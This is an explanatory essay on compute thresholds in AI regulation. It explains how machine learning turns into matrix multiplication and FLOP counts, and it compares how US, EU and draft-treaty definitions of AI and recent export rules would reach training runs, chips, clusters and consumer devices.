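# Which Part of Machine Learning a Limit on Computing Power Could Restrict

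## How machine learning uses a computer, layer by layer

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns patterns from data instead of following instructions that a person wrote. The largest systems need so much calculation that lawmakers now use computing power, or "compute", as a way to regulate them. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties based on how much calculation went into training a model. These two rules apply at different layers of a process that runs from a single piece of arithmetic up to a building full of machines.

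### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply two of them, take a row of the first and a column of the second, multiply the numbers in pairs, and add the products. Suppose the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The answer is another 2-by-2 matrix:

- top left: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19
- top right: 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
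- bottom left: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43
- bottom right: 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

That took eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one basic arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Engineers would usually count 16, because the standard formula pairs every multiplication with an addition. Multiplying an N-by-P matrix by a P-by-M matrix takes 2 × N × P × M FLOP, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind. For large matrices, the difference between the two counts is a negligible share of the total.

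A neural network, the design behind current general-purpose AI, does the same thing with bigger grids. It passes numbers through successive rows of simple units. Engineers call each row a "layer" (called a network layer below, to distinguish it from the layers at which a rule could apply). Every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. To get a unit's output, the computer multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and biases are the model's parameters.

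The multiply-and-add part is the row-times-column procedure again, with inputs in one matrix and weights in the other. *AI Acceleration*, a chapter of the textbook *Machine Learning Systems*, describes a network layer with 256 inputs and 512 outputs that processes 32 examples at once. This layer needs 32 × 512 × 256, or about 4.2 million, multiply-and-add steps, compared with eight in the 2-by-2 case. According to the chapter, matrix multiplications and convolutions, a closely related operation, make up over 95% of all neural network computation.

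Most leading models use a network design called the transformer. How To Scale Your Model describes a version in which each layer multiplies its inputs by seven different matrices of weights. Two more matrix multiplications form the core of "attention", the step that relates each word of a text to the others. Designers build models this way partly because doubling the sides of every matrix multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data that the chip must fetch by only four. A chip running a bigger model therefore spends less of its time waiting for data.

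### Gradient descent

A new network starts with more or less random weights, so its outputs are useless. Gradient descent is the standard way to improve them. *Linear regression*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, describes it as a loop that calculates the error, finds the direction to move the parameters to reduce it, moves them a small amount that way, and repeats.

The one-parameter model y = wx illustrates how training works. If the only training example has x = 2 and y = 6, the correct w is 3. Starting from w = 1, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The gradient is the slope of that error as w changes, 2 × x × (wx − y), which here is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. It is negative, so the error falls as w rises. The update subtracts the gradient times a chosen step size from w. With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. Further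 rounds repeat the same calculation with the updated w.

| Updates so far | w | Prediction | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 5.136 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

After ten updates w is about 2.99. The step size matters. At 0.3 the first update would overshoot to w = 5.8 and raise the error to 31.36, and each later update would raise it further. Practitioners have many ways to choose the step and smooth the path, but *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats all the standard methods in deep learning as variations on computing the gradient and stepping in the opposite direction.

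A large model differs from this example mainly in having billions of parameters to adjust at once. The computer first runs the network forwards to get its outputs, then works backwards from the error to find the gradient for every weight. For each weight matrix, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two, one to get the gradient for the weights and one to pass the error back to the previous network layer, so gradient descent is mostly matrix multiplication. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per example as running the model (the usual formula for estimating a training run's total also relies on this ratio). The textbook network layer with 256 inputs would need about 8.4 million FLOP to run and 25 million to train on the same 32 examples.

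### Training, inference and the two units

Training covers everything that sets or changes a model's parameters. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs without changing its parameters. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a trip is using inference.

Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model.

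Training and inference are distinct in principle, but they often overlap. Reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, rewards a model for good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The model has to produce those outputs first, so this kind of training includes inference. The balance between the two has also been shifting. "Reasoning" systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing during inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to this extra computing and to post-training, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pre-training runs.

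Producing an answer from a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing than training the model. But across hundreds of millions of users, inference can use several orders of magnitude more computing in total than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Amazon's cloud division has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its machine learning workload. That estimate is a few years old and comes from a single company, but it suggests that a busy AI data centre isn't necessarily training a model.

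FLOP measures an amount of calculation, and FLOP/s measures its speed. The Institute for Law & AI article compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the reading on the speedometer. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, performs 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day if it never idles. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Twenty thousand would take 50 days, and a single chip would take more than 2,700 years. A limit on FLOP would apply equally to all three cases. A limit on FLOP/s would distinguish between them, but it wouldn't restrict how long the machines run.

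Legal drafters cannot rely on common usage for these terms, because general dictionaries disagree on whether a "flop" is an operation or a rate. Until the late 1980s, a widespread definition also counted a multiplication and the addition after it as one flop, which would halve most of the totals above. Chips also work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so a speed means little without the number format.

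### From the operation to the device

An ordinary central processor can do all the arithmetic. *AI Acceleration* estimates that it performs perhaps 100 billion operations per second on neural networks; specialized chips exceed 100 trillion. Many of the specialized chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built to draw video games. Drawing a scene and multiplying matrices both involve doing the same simple calculation on many pieces of data at once. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, was trained on two gaming cards. Chipmakers have since developed separate products for data centres, with circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. Gaming cards, laptops and phones have gained AI hardware too.

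One chip is too slow and has too little memory for a large model, so developers link many chips into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. The parts are usually close together, in a building called a data centre, because communication over longer distances takes more time. According to the same paper, a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

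A rule could apply at any point on this path, but what an official could count or take away depends on what kind of thing is at that point.

| Layer | Example | Kind | What an official could count or seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Multiplying two matrices | Idea | Nothing to seize; a computer can tally each use in FLOP |
| Training method | Gradient descent | Idea | Nothing to seize; the method is in every textbook |
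| Training run | Pre-training a language model | Event | FLOP and dates, from records; an official could halt the run |
| AI chip | Nvidia H100 | Object | Units and FLOP/s; an official could seize it |
| Cluster | 20,000 linked H100s in a data centre | Object | Chips, FLOP/s, network speed and power; an official could shut it down |
| Consumer device | Gaming card, laptop, phone | Object | Units sold; seizure would mean going into homes |

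Ideas are the hardest to withhold because anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use of it doesn't limit anyone else's. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Chips are easier to withhold because capacity that one person is using is unavailable to everyone else, and whoever holds the chip can cut others off by unplugging it.

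A training run falls between the two. It has a beginning and an end and uses a definite amount of computing, although developers and lawmakers have no agreed standard for which steps to count. It leaves behind records and a file of parameters. The file is like an idea in that copies of it can spread as easily as a published paper.

A rule that attaches only to objects has a problem, because the harmful activity, whatever a legislature takes it to be, is something people do with those objects. The layers that are easiest to count also tend to reveal the least about use. A chip multiplies matrices in the same way for a permitted job and a banned one. An inspector who has found a data centre cannot tell from outside which models it holds, and most data centres run other work alongside AI.

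### Five tests for a layer

Lawyers have met this kind of problem before. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew on legal principles in the EU and the United States to list six requirements for a legal definition. One of them, that people without expert knowledge can understand it, is mostly a matter of good wording. The other five depend heavily on the layer, and they can pull against each other. By Schuett's own assessment, which he calls subjective, definitions based on a technical approach such as reinforcement learning are precise and easy to apply, yet they take in harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Recast as questions about computing power, the five are:

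1. Does a rule at this layer catch the activity that its drafters have in mind? A limit on very large training runs, for example, does nothing about a small specialized model with a dangerous use.
2. What else does it catch? Schuett's example is a program that plays games, which a rule on reinforcement learning would cover for no good reason. In EU law the principle of proportionality forbids going further than the objective requires.
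3. Can anyone count it? The rule needs a unit and a way of adding up, so that a company can work out beforehand which side of the line it is on. American courts can strike down a law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.
4. Can anyone inspect it? This is a separate matter from counting. A developer may know the FLOP total of a training run to within a few percent while an outsider sees only a building that uses a lot of electricity. What matters is whether someone who does not trust the developer can check the figure, and what else that person would have to see along the way.
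5. How long will it hold? Chips get faster, and better algorithms get the same result from less arithmetic. A number that singles out the most powerful systems in the year a law passes may cover ordinary products a few years later, or miss a dangerous model that needed less computing than anyone expected.

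## Defining the AI activity the rule should cover

A rule has to name the activity it restricts before anyone can test a layer against it. Legislators have defined AI by what a system does, such as making predictions, by the technique it uses, such as machine learning, and by the resources that went into building it. A US export control of January 2025, since withdrawn by the government, defined it by resources. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains, the control covered the unpublished parameters of any model whose training took 10^26 operations, whatever the model was for.

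Real laws often mix the three. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legislation, traces nearly all legal definitions of AI to four earlier definitions. The oldest, in a 2018 US defence act, has five parts, and a system that fits any of them counts as AI. One part describes behaviour, namely performing tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. Another refers to a set of techniques, "including machine learning".

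The handbook also describes how drafters copy definitions from one law to another, often without noticing the assumptions that come with them. This has become riskier in the United States because a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, weakened agencies' power to interpret unclear statutes. Congress therefore can't count on an agency to clarify a vague term later.

### Three definitions

**The United States.** The U.S. Code (2024, title 15, section 9401(3)) defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition adds that such systems use inputs from people and machines to "perceive real and virtual environments", turn what they perceive into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and apply those models "to formulate options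 for information or action".

This definition is based on behaviour and doesn't specify a technique or an amount of computing. Under its first sentence alone, a spreadsheet that projects next month's sales might qualify. The second sentence narrows the definition a little by requiring the system to build models by automated analysis.

**The European Union.** The AI Act's definition of an "AI system" has seven elements, by the count in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025):

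- it is machine-based;
- its designers meant it to work with some degree of autonomy;
- it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment";
- it has objectives, explicit or implicit;
- it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs";
- the outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions;
- they can influence physical or virtual environments.

Because of the word "may", a system that never changes after release can still qualify. Whether a system qualifies depends mostly on the word "infers". The Commission takes this to refer mainly to how people built the system, in particular whether they used machine learning or an approach based on logic and encoded knowledge. The definition is therefore partly a test of technique, even though it appears to describe behaviour.

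The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and issued them formally that July. They place four groups of software outside the definition:

- systems that improve, speed up or approximate established mathematical optimization, where the Commission mentions "linear or logistic regression methods";
- basic data processing, such as a database query or an ordinary spreadsheet;
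- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves using scoring rules written by hand;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

The Commission accepts that some of the optimization systems infer, but excludes them because it considers that they don't go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as a sign of this. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

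The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction, published a model treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AI as a computational system whose tasks require cognition, planning or learning, or involve "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". It also covers systems that work "under varying and unpredictable conditions" or can learn from experience.

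Read literally, the definition covers a script that deletes old files every night, since deleting a file is an action in a cyber domain. The authors call the definition "possibly too broad" and want a later draft to make clear that it excludes obviously safe software such as spellcheck or image recognition.

Scher and colleagues adapted their broad wording from a US Senate bill to protect AI whistleblowers. A loose definition does little harm in such a law, because at worst a few more employees can report wrongdoing safely, but it matters more in a treaty that prohibits things. Parts of the text also resemble the 2018 defence act but omit two of its qualifiers, which referred to "human-like" cognition in one part and to the absence of significant human oversight in another.

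### Five systems, three answers

Five ordinary systems show where the definitions differ.

The first is a spam filter that uses logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI. It gives each word a weight, adds the weights of the words in a message to a starting value, and converts the total into a probability that the message is spam. Suppose the starting value is −3, "winner" adds 2 and "free" adds 1.5. A message with both words scores 0.5, which means a 62% chance of spam. If the message also contains "meeting", with a weight of −2, the chance drops to 18%. The filter is mathematically a single unit of a neural network, and developers often set its weights by gradient descent.

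The second is neural upscaling in a video game. The game draws each frame at low resolution, and a neural network on the player's graphics card fills in the missing pixels. The third is a weather model that has learned from decades of records to forecast without solving the equations of physics. The fourth is a shopping site's recommender, which has learned from past purchases what products to show. The last is a chatbot.

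The entries in the table are interpretations of each definition's wording. A court could disagree with them, especially those marked "probably".

| System | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression spam filter | In: predicts whether a message is junk and decides where it goes | Unclear: the guidelines include learned spam filters but exclude logistic regression methods | In: learns from experience |
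| Neural upscaling in a game | Probably in: predicts pixels in a virtual environment, though a pixel is hardly an "option" | Probably in: uses deep learning to produce images, but its maker could argue that it is an excluded shortcut | Probably in: has to cope with whatever the player does |
| Machine-learning weather model | In, if a forecast that people act on "influences" an environment | In if it learned the whole forecast from data; out if it only speeds up a physics model | In: learns from experience |
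| Shopping recommender | In: the text names recommendations | In: the text names recommendations, and the system learned them from data | In: learns from shoppers' behaviour |
| Chatbot | In: each word it produces is a prediction, though the text doesn't mention content | In: the text names content, and the guidelines give GPT technology as an example | In: carries out tasks that require cognition |

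The strangest case is the spam filter. The Commission uses one trained on labelled e-mails to illustrate supervised learning, which the definition clearly covers. Nine paragraphs later, it excludes logistic regression methods. That sentence could exclude logistic regression itself or only software that makes it run faster, and the explanation that follows, which refers to "those models" having the capacity to infer, doesn't settle which. A company might therefore run two spam filters of equal accuracy, one a logistic regression and the other a small neural network, and find that the law covers only the second.

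Whether upscaling counts as AI is arguable for another reason. The guidelines give a system that learns by predicting missing pixels as an example of AI, and an upscaler does something very similar. But they also exclude machine learning that speeds up an established physics simulation, such as cloud or turbulence modelling. Working out how light falls on a game's scenery is a kind of physics simulation, and upscaling reduces how much of it has to be done. Upscaling probably still counts as AI because it generates new images that go straight to the user, but its maker would have an argument against this in court.

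The EU text at least sorts the five to some extent, but it does so by how old or how auxiliary a technique is, which has little to do with danger or computing power. None of the three definitions separates the chatbot from the shopping recommender, and all three probably cover the upscaler that runs in millions of living rooms.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the rule. Suppose the spam filter has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Scoring a message takes about 20,000 FLOP, and adjusting the weights takes about as many again. Training on 100,000 messages, ten times over, takes 4 × 10^10 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would finish in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The MIRI draft treaty doesn't restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is 250 billion times as much, so the spam filter is legally AI under the treaty but carries no obligations for anyone.

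The AI Act is similar. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under it, because the duties depend on further tests of risk. A broad definition is tolerable when another test follows it, but it becomes a serious problem when a duty attaches to "AI" directly. For example, a ban on running AI on home computers that used the treaty's definition, with no further test, would make spellcheck illegal on those computers.

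### The trouble with narrowing it

Scher and colleagues held back from the obvious fix, a narrower definition of AI, because a treaty that prohibited only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for another kind of AI that the treaty doesn't cover and race ahead with it. They write that a tailored definition would be easier to craft if advanced AI were always going to mean large language models trained on specialized hardware.

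The field's history gives this worry some support. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis relied on rules that programmers wrote after consulting doctors. A drafter at the time could reasonably have defined AI as software that applies encoded expert knowledge, and that definition would have missed today's chatbots. A milder version of the problem arose after ChatGPT's release in 2022, when Adams and colleagues describe a push to amend behavioural definitions to cover systems that generate text and images. The US definition, from a 2020 act, still doesn't mention content. It probably covers chatbots, but only on the argument that each word they produce is a prediction.

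A ban would add a motive that was missing in those cases, because anyone who found a method outside the definition could carry on while their competitors had to stop. We can only guess how likely such a method is. Broad wording would make it illegal, but the treaty's enforcement depends on finding and watching chips, so a new method that needed few of them would be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would probably need updating if such a method appeared.

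The more immediate problem with a broad definition is that if it covers almost all software, what the law prohibits in practice depends on which cases officials choose to pursue. The treaty tries to manage this by letting a technical body authorize exceptions, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Officials can grant an exception much faster than governments can amend a treaty. But a company planning a product can't know in advance whether it will get one, and companies have a reason to lobby for each exception.

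### Misspecified proxies

Both failures arise because drafters of legal rules often can't write down the thing they care about, so they use a proxy, something easier to check, in its place. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for good judgement at the wheel. A proxy is misspecified when it matches its target badly. The driving age keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 40-year-olds on, but most people accept these errors because examining everyone's judgement would be worse.

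The MIRI draft targets artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI with enough "superhuman cognitive performance" that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition describes the danger the draft is meant to prevent, but it is useless as a test because nobody could safely try it on a finished model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting system can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training. They instead limit the number of operations, a proxy that is relatively easy to define and measure.

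The treaty then joins the two by providing that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An enforcer therefore needs to prove only that the developer exceeded the computing limits without permission. The drawback is that a group of hospitals that trained an oversized diagnostic model without asking would also be assumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

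The Commission's exclusions depend on a weaker proxy, which is how long a method has been in use. The Commission treats long-established methods as simple and seems to assume that simple methods are harmless. That assumption is doubtful, because a logistic regression that screens job applicants could treat them just as unfairly as a neural network would. If the exclusion really covers such a regression, the AI Act would not apply to the kind of system its drafters worried about, because the mathematics is old.

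No wording removes these errors, so a drafter has to decide which kind is worse. If missing one dangerous project could lead to human extinction, as MIRI's researchers believe, it makes sense to cover many harmless ones unnecessarily. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will mostly see the burden on harmless software. People often disagree about how to define AI because they disagree about the size of the risk, and better drafting won't resolve that.

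### Leaving AI undefined

Another option is not to define AI at all. Nicholas Garcia argues for this in the closing essay of the handbook by Adams and colleagues. He sees drafters' continuing difficulty as a sign that "AI" is a changing collection of techniques and business practices, shaped as much by marketing as by engineering, rather than a stable category of technology. He also observes that many laws that define AI depend mainly on other terms, such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision". Sometimes those terms would be enough on their own.

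Garcia asks drafters to consider whether a law needs to cover AI as such to achieve its aims. If it doesn't, defining AI adds another way for the law to fail. For example, a statute that prohibits deceiving people for money applies whether the swindler uses a chatbot or a telephone. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that Congress has considered in several versions, is close to this approach. It regulates "automated decision systems" according to the decisions they affect, and its definition needed no update when ChatGPT appeared. Garcia accepts that defining AI is often unavoidable.

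Limits on computing power partly fit this argument. The MIRI draft already takes a similar approach to hardware. It says there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so its monitoring rule applies to any sufficiently fast cluster that someone could configure for AI, regardless of how the hardware is labeled.

A rule that limits training has to define training. If it capped the number of operations in any computation, it would also restrict work that involves no machine learning. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10^18 operations per second, so one running a conventional climate simulation would pass 10^22 operations in under three hours and 10^24, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training altogether, in less than twelve days. To exempt such simulations, the rule needs wording that distinguishes training from other computation, and that wording is a definition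 of the regulated activity even if the rule doesn't call it one.

Laws about harm also tend to take effect after the harm has happened. That suits fraud, but not the concerns of people who want a limit on computing because they expect the first serious failure to be irreversible. Garcia's approach looks much more attractive to someone who thinks AI's harms will mostly be familiar ones on a larger scale.

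### Separating uses that share a chip

A drafter can also start from a broad category and exempt particular uses. The US chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and withdrew the control on model parameters has such an exemption. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), computing that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems" is exempt.

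Such systems are "SI tools" that are "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" items to users. The items must be "commercial products, services, or content", and the suggestions must be based on "user behavior, transaction history, or item attributes". Anyone relying on the exemption must also file an online report with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls.

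In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" ("SI"). The order, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the meaning that artificial intelligence already has in section 9401(3). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes this as a change of name and not of scope. US government usage of "Super Intelligence" therefore includes a program that recommends clothing, while "superintelligence" in the MIRI draft means a machine able to destroy humanity. Negotiators working from both documents would have to resolve this difference early.

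The borrowed definition may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Federal contracts, grants and guidance already rely on section 9401(3), so if Congress rewrites it, their scope could change even if nobody amends them.

The exemption separates recommenders from chatbots, which the broad definitions group together. Both can run on the same chip, but the exemption distinguishes them by purpose. This makes it fairly durable, since a retailer can switch to a completely new method of ranking products without losing it. A technique-based exclusion like the Commission's would need updating to cover the new method.

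The definition uses "exclusively" twice, which sets a strict standard. A shop that uses a general-purpose language model to rank its products probably does not qualify, because the model was not designed only for ranking. A recommender that also writes product descriptions does not qualify either, because it is not used only for recommending. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes recommenders as systems used "primarily" to filter and suggest, a looser standard than the rule's. It is also unclear whether "commercial" applies to "content" as well as to "products". If it does, a feed of home videos may fall outside the exemption even when the company running it makes its money from advertising.

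Purpose is also harder to check than technique. An official enforcing a technique-based exclusion could read the code to see whether it contains a logistic regression. But a data centre that ranks products all day could train a language model on the same chips at night, and the customer's report to the agency would look the same. Someone would have to examine what the machines were running to detect the training.

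## Restricting matrix multiplication

A rule could avoid having to define AI or determine a program's purpose by restricting matrix multiplication itself. The operation has an exact definition, and a computer that trains or runs a modern model does little else. But many other programs use it too, and chip designers have added circuits for it to almost every kind of processor over the past decade.

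### Its share of AI and of science

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) found that matrix multiplication accounted for 99.80% of the FLOP in training one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (Mickeler, Lion and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 99.43% for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when it processes 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at once. For a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) attributes over 90% of the training FLOP to the network layers that multiply by stored weights. That figure excludes the matrix multiplications inside attention, so matrix multiplication's full share is higher.

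Matrix multiplication's share of running time is lower than its share of operations, and it varies more. In the BERT layer, matrix multiplication took only 61% of the time, because the chip spent much of the rest moving data. *DECA* (2025) reports that on a server without AI chips, matrix multiplication takes between 85% and 97% of the time that Llama2-70B, a model from Meta, needs to produce a token, depending on the type of memory. A rule that counted operations would therefore give steadier results than one that counted hours, and it would cover AI about as reliably as any rule could.

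A limit on matrix multiplication would also affect other kinds of computing, but how much varies widely by program. In *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), Domke, Vatai and colleagues ran 77 benchmark programs, most of them stand-ins for scientific work, and recorded how long each spent multiplying matrices. Only ten used matrix multiplication or related library routines, and the average across all 77 was 3.5% of running time. Linpack, the test used to rank the world's supercomputers, had the largest share, at 77%. A quark physics simulation spent 40% and a chemistry program 26%. Matrix multiplication keeps a processor unusually busy, so its share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than its share of running time.

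Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, found that matrix multiplication in the high-precision format scientists prefer dominated only one of 11 applications and benchmarks. They estimate that large, dense matrix multiplication is the main computation in less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, which has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells chips designed for the rest of scientific computing, but their result agrees with the earlier one.

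Science still needs matrix multiplication. Domke and colleagues also examined 4,371 software packages for supercomputers and found that 70% depend, directly or through other packages, on a library of matrix routines, or 51% if the many add-on packages for the programming languages Python and R are excluded. On Japan's K computer, programs that probably contained a matrix multiplication routine used 53% of the machine time in one year, though the records don't show how much of that time was spent in the routine. A ban on matrix multiplication would break something like half of all scientific software, even though most of that software barely uses the operation.

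A quota would do less damage than a ban, but very large machines would still reach it. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second and devotes 3.5% of them to matrix multiplication would reach a quota of 10^22 FLOP in a little over three days.

### Graphics and signals

Drawing a three-dimensional scene starts with matrix multiplication. To rotate a point at (3, 1) a quarter turn counterclockwise around the origin, a program multiplies it by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which gives (−1, 3). Games do the same in three dimensions with 4-by-4 matrices, which can also shift a point and add perspective. Each point takes 32 FLOP. A scene with a million points, redrawn 60 times a second, needs about 1.9 billion FLOP per second, or roughly two millionths of what an H100 can do.

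Signal processing also uses matrix multiplication. The JPEG format for photographs divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and transforms each block with the equivalent of two matrix multiplications. Most software uses a shortcut that gets the same answer in fewer steps, and a court would have to decide whether the shortcut counts as matrix multiplication. Wi-Fi routers with several antennas use matrices to separate overlapping signals.

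The matrices in these older uses are tiny, so a drafter could try to exempt them by size, though this would have worked better a few years ago. In March 2026 Microsoft announced new matrix functions for DirectX, the programming interface through which most Windows games control graphics hardware. The existing functions could multiply a matrix by a single column of numbers, but according to Microsoft's *GDC 2026* (2026), sharpening low-resolution frames, removing visual noise and running language models all require multiplying one matrix by another. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm have committed to supporting the new functions.

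Microsoft's *D3D12 LinAlg Matrix Preview* (April 2026) describes three modes. The smallest suits a neural network that computes lighting while a game draws a scene, the next suits image processing and machine learning, and the largest suits "LLM-like networks". A code sample for the largest mode multiplies two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, which takes about 2.1 billion FLOP. A game and a chatbot would issue the same instruction. The size of a matrix multiplication no longer distinguishes graphics from AI, because a growing part of graphics is AI.

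### The "just math" objection

In March 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". A year earlier he had called the regulation of AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism". Ben Horowitz, his partner in a firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, complained in 2024 about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that Horowitz was attacking rules for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size.

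Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, answered Andreessen at a conference that November. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, quotes him as asking "Isn't your brain just math?" Amodei noted that a neuron also sums up signals. He said the whole universe is math in that sense, so calling something math can't show that it is harmless.

Amodei's reply refutes the idea that mathematics is harmless by nature, but it doesn't answer a stronger version of the objection. People can do mathematics on any computer, so a government that wanted to control it would have to monitor every computer. This would be a strong argument against a law that actually restricted matrix multiplication, because officials could enforce such a law only by looking inside every phone that edits a photograph.

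The rules that Andreessen and Horowitz were attacking used the amount of arithmetic to decide which models to cover, without restricting arithmetic itself, much as a road law might apply only to lorries above a certain weight. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A California bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have imposed safety duties on models above the same threshold that also cost at least $100 million. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, defended the threshold as a way to exclude models that existing evidence had shown to be incapable of critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the bill, saw the simplicity of adding and multiplying as an advantage because it makes the total easy to count. Horowitz's question about cancer is fair, but it concerns where to set a threshold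 and what duties to attach to it.

Another reply is that a law can restrict machines that perform an operation exceptionally well without restricting the operation itself. Export controls on centrifuges that can enrich uranium, for example, do not restrict spinning in general. The comparison makes chip rules look slightly more clear-cut than they are, because a hospital's blood centrifuge cannot enrich uranium at all, whereas a gaming card can train a small language model. AI chips differ from ordinary chips in degree, so any law that relies on the difference has to set a numerical threshold.

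### Could a chip be incapable of AI?

This question became practical in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for joint US and Chinese regulation of AI chips. The proposal is mostly about data centres, but if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan might call for redesigning consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea, arguing that such a redesign would make taxes or limits on laptops and phones unnecessary.

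Sceptics replied that the phrase "non-AI-capable chip" makes no sense. Graphics and AI both use linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices, and linear algebra is mostly multiplication and addition. A chip that couldn't multiply and add would have little use. Allowing these operations for games but blocking them for AI would require some way to detect how the owner was using the chip, which is the surveillance that Alexander had said wouldn't be necessary.

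Defenders answered that "capable" should mean capable at a useful speed. Training a large model takes large circuits for multiplying matrices, other circuits close by for the steps in between, and a great deal of fast memory to supply them with data. Few other jobs need that combination. A chip without it could still train a model in principle, but too slowly to be useful. Sceptics replied that once money depended on the definition, manufacturers would design chips that fell just short of it. They also argued that ordinary hardware keeps improving, so a chip that is too slow to train today's models may be fast enough to train equally good ones in ten years.

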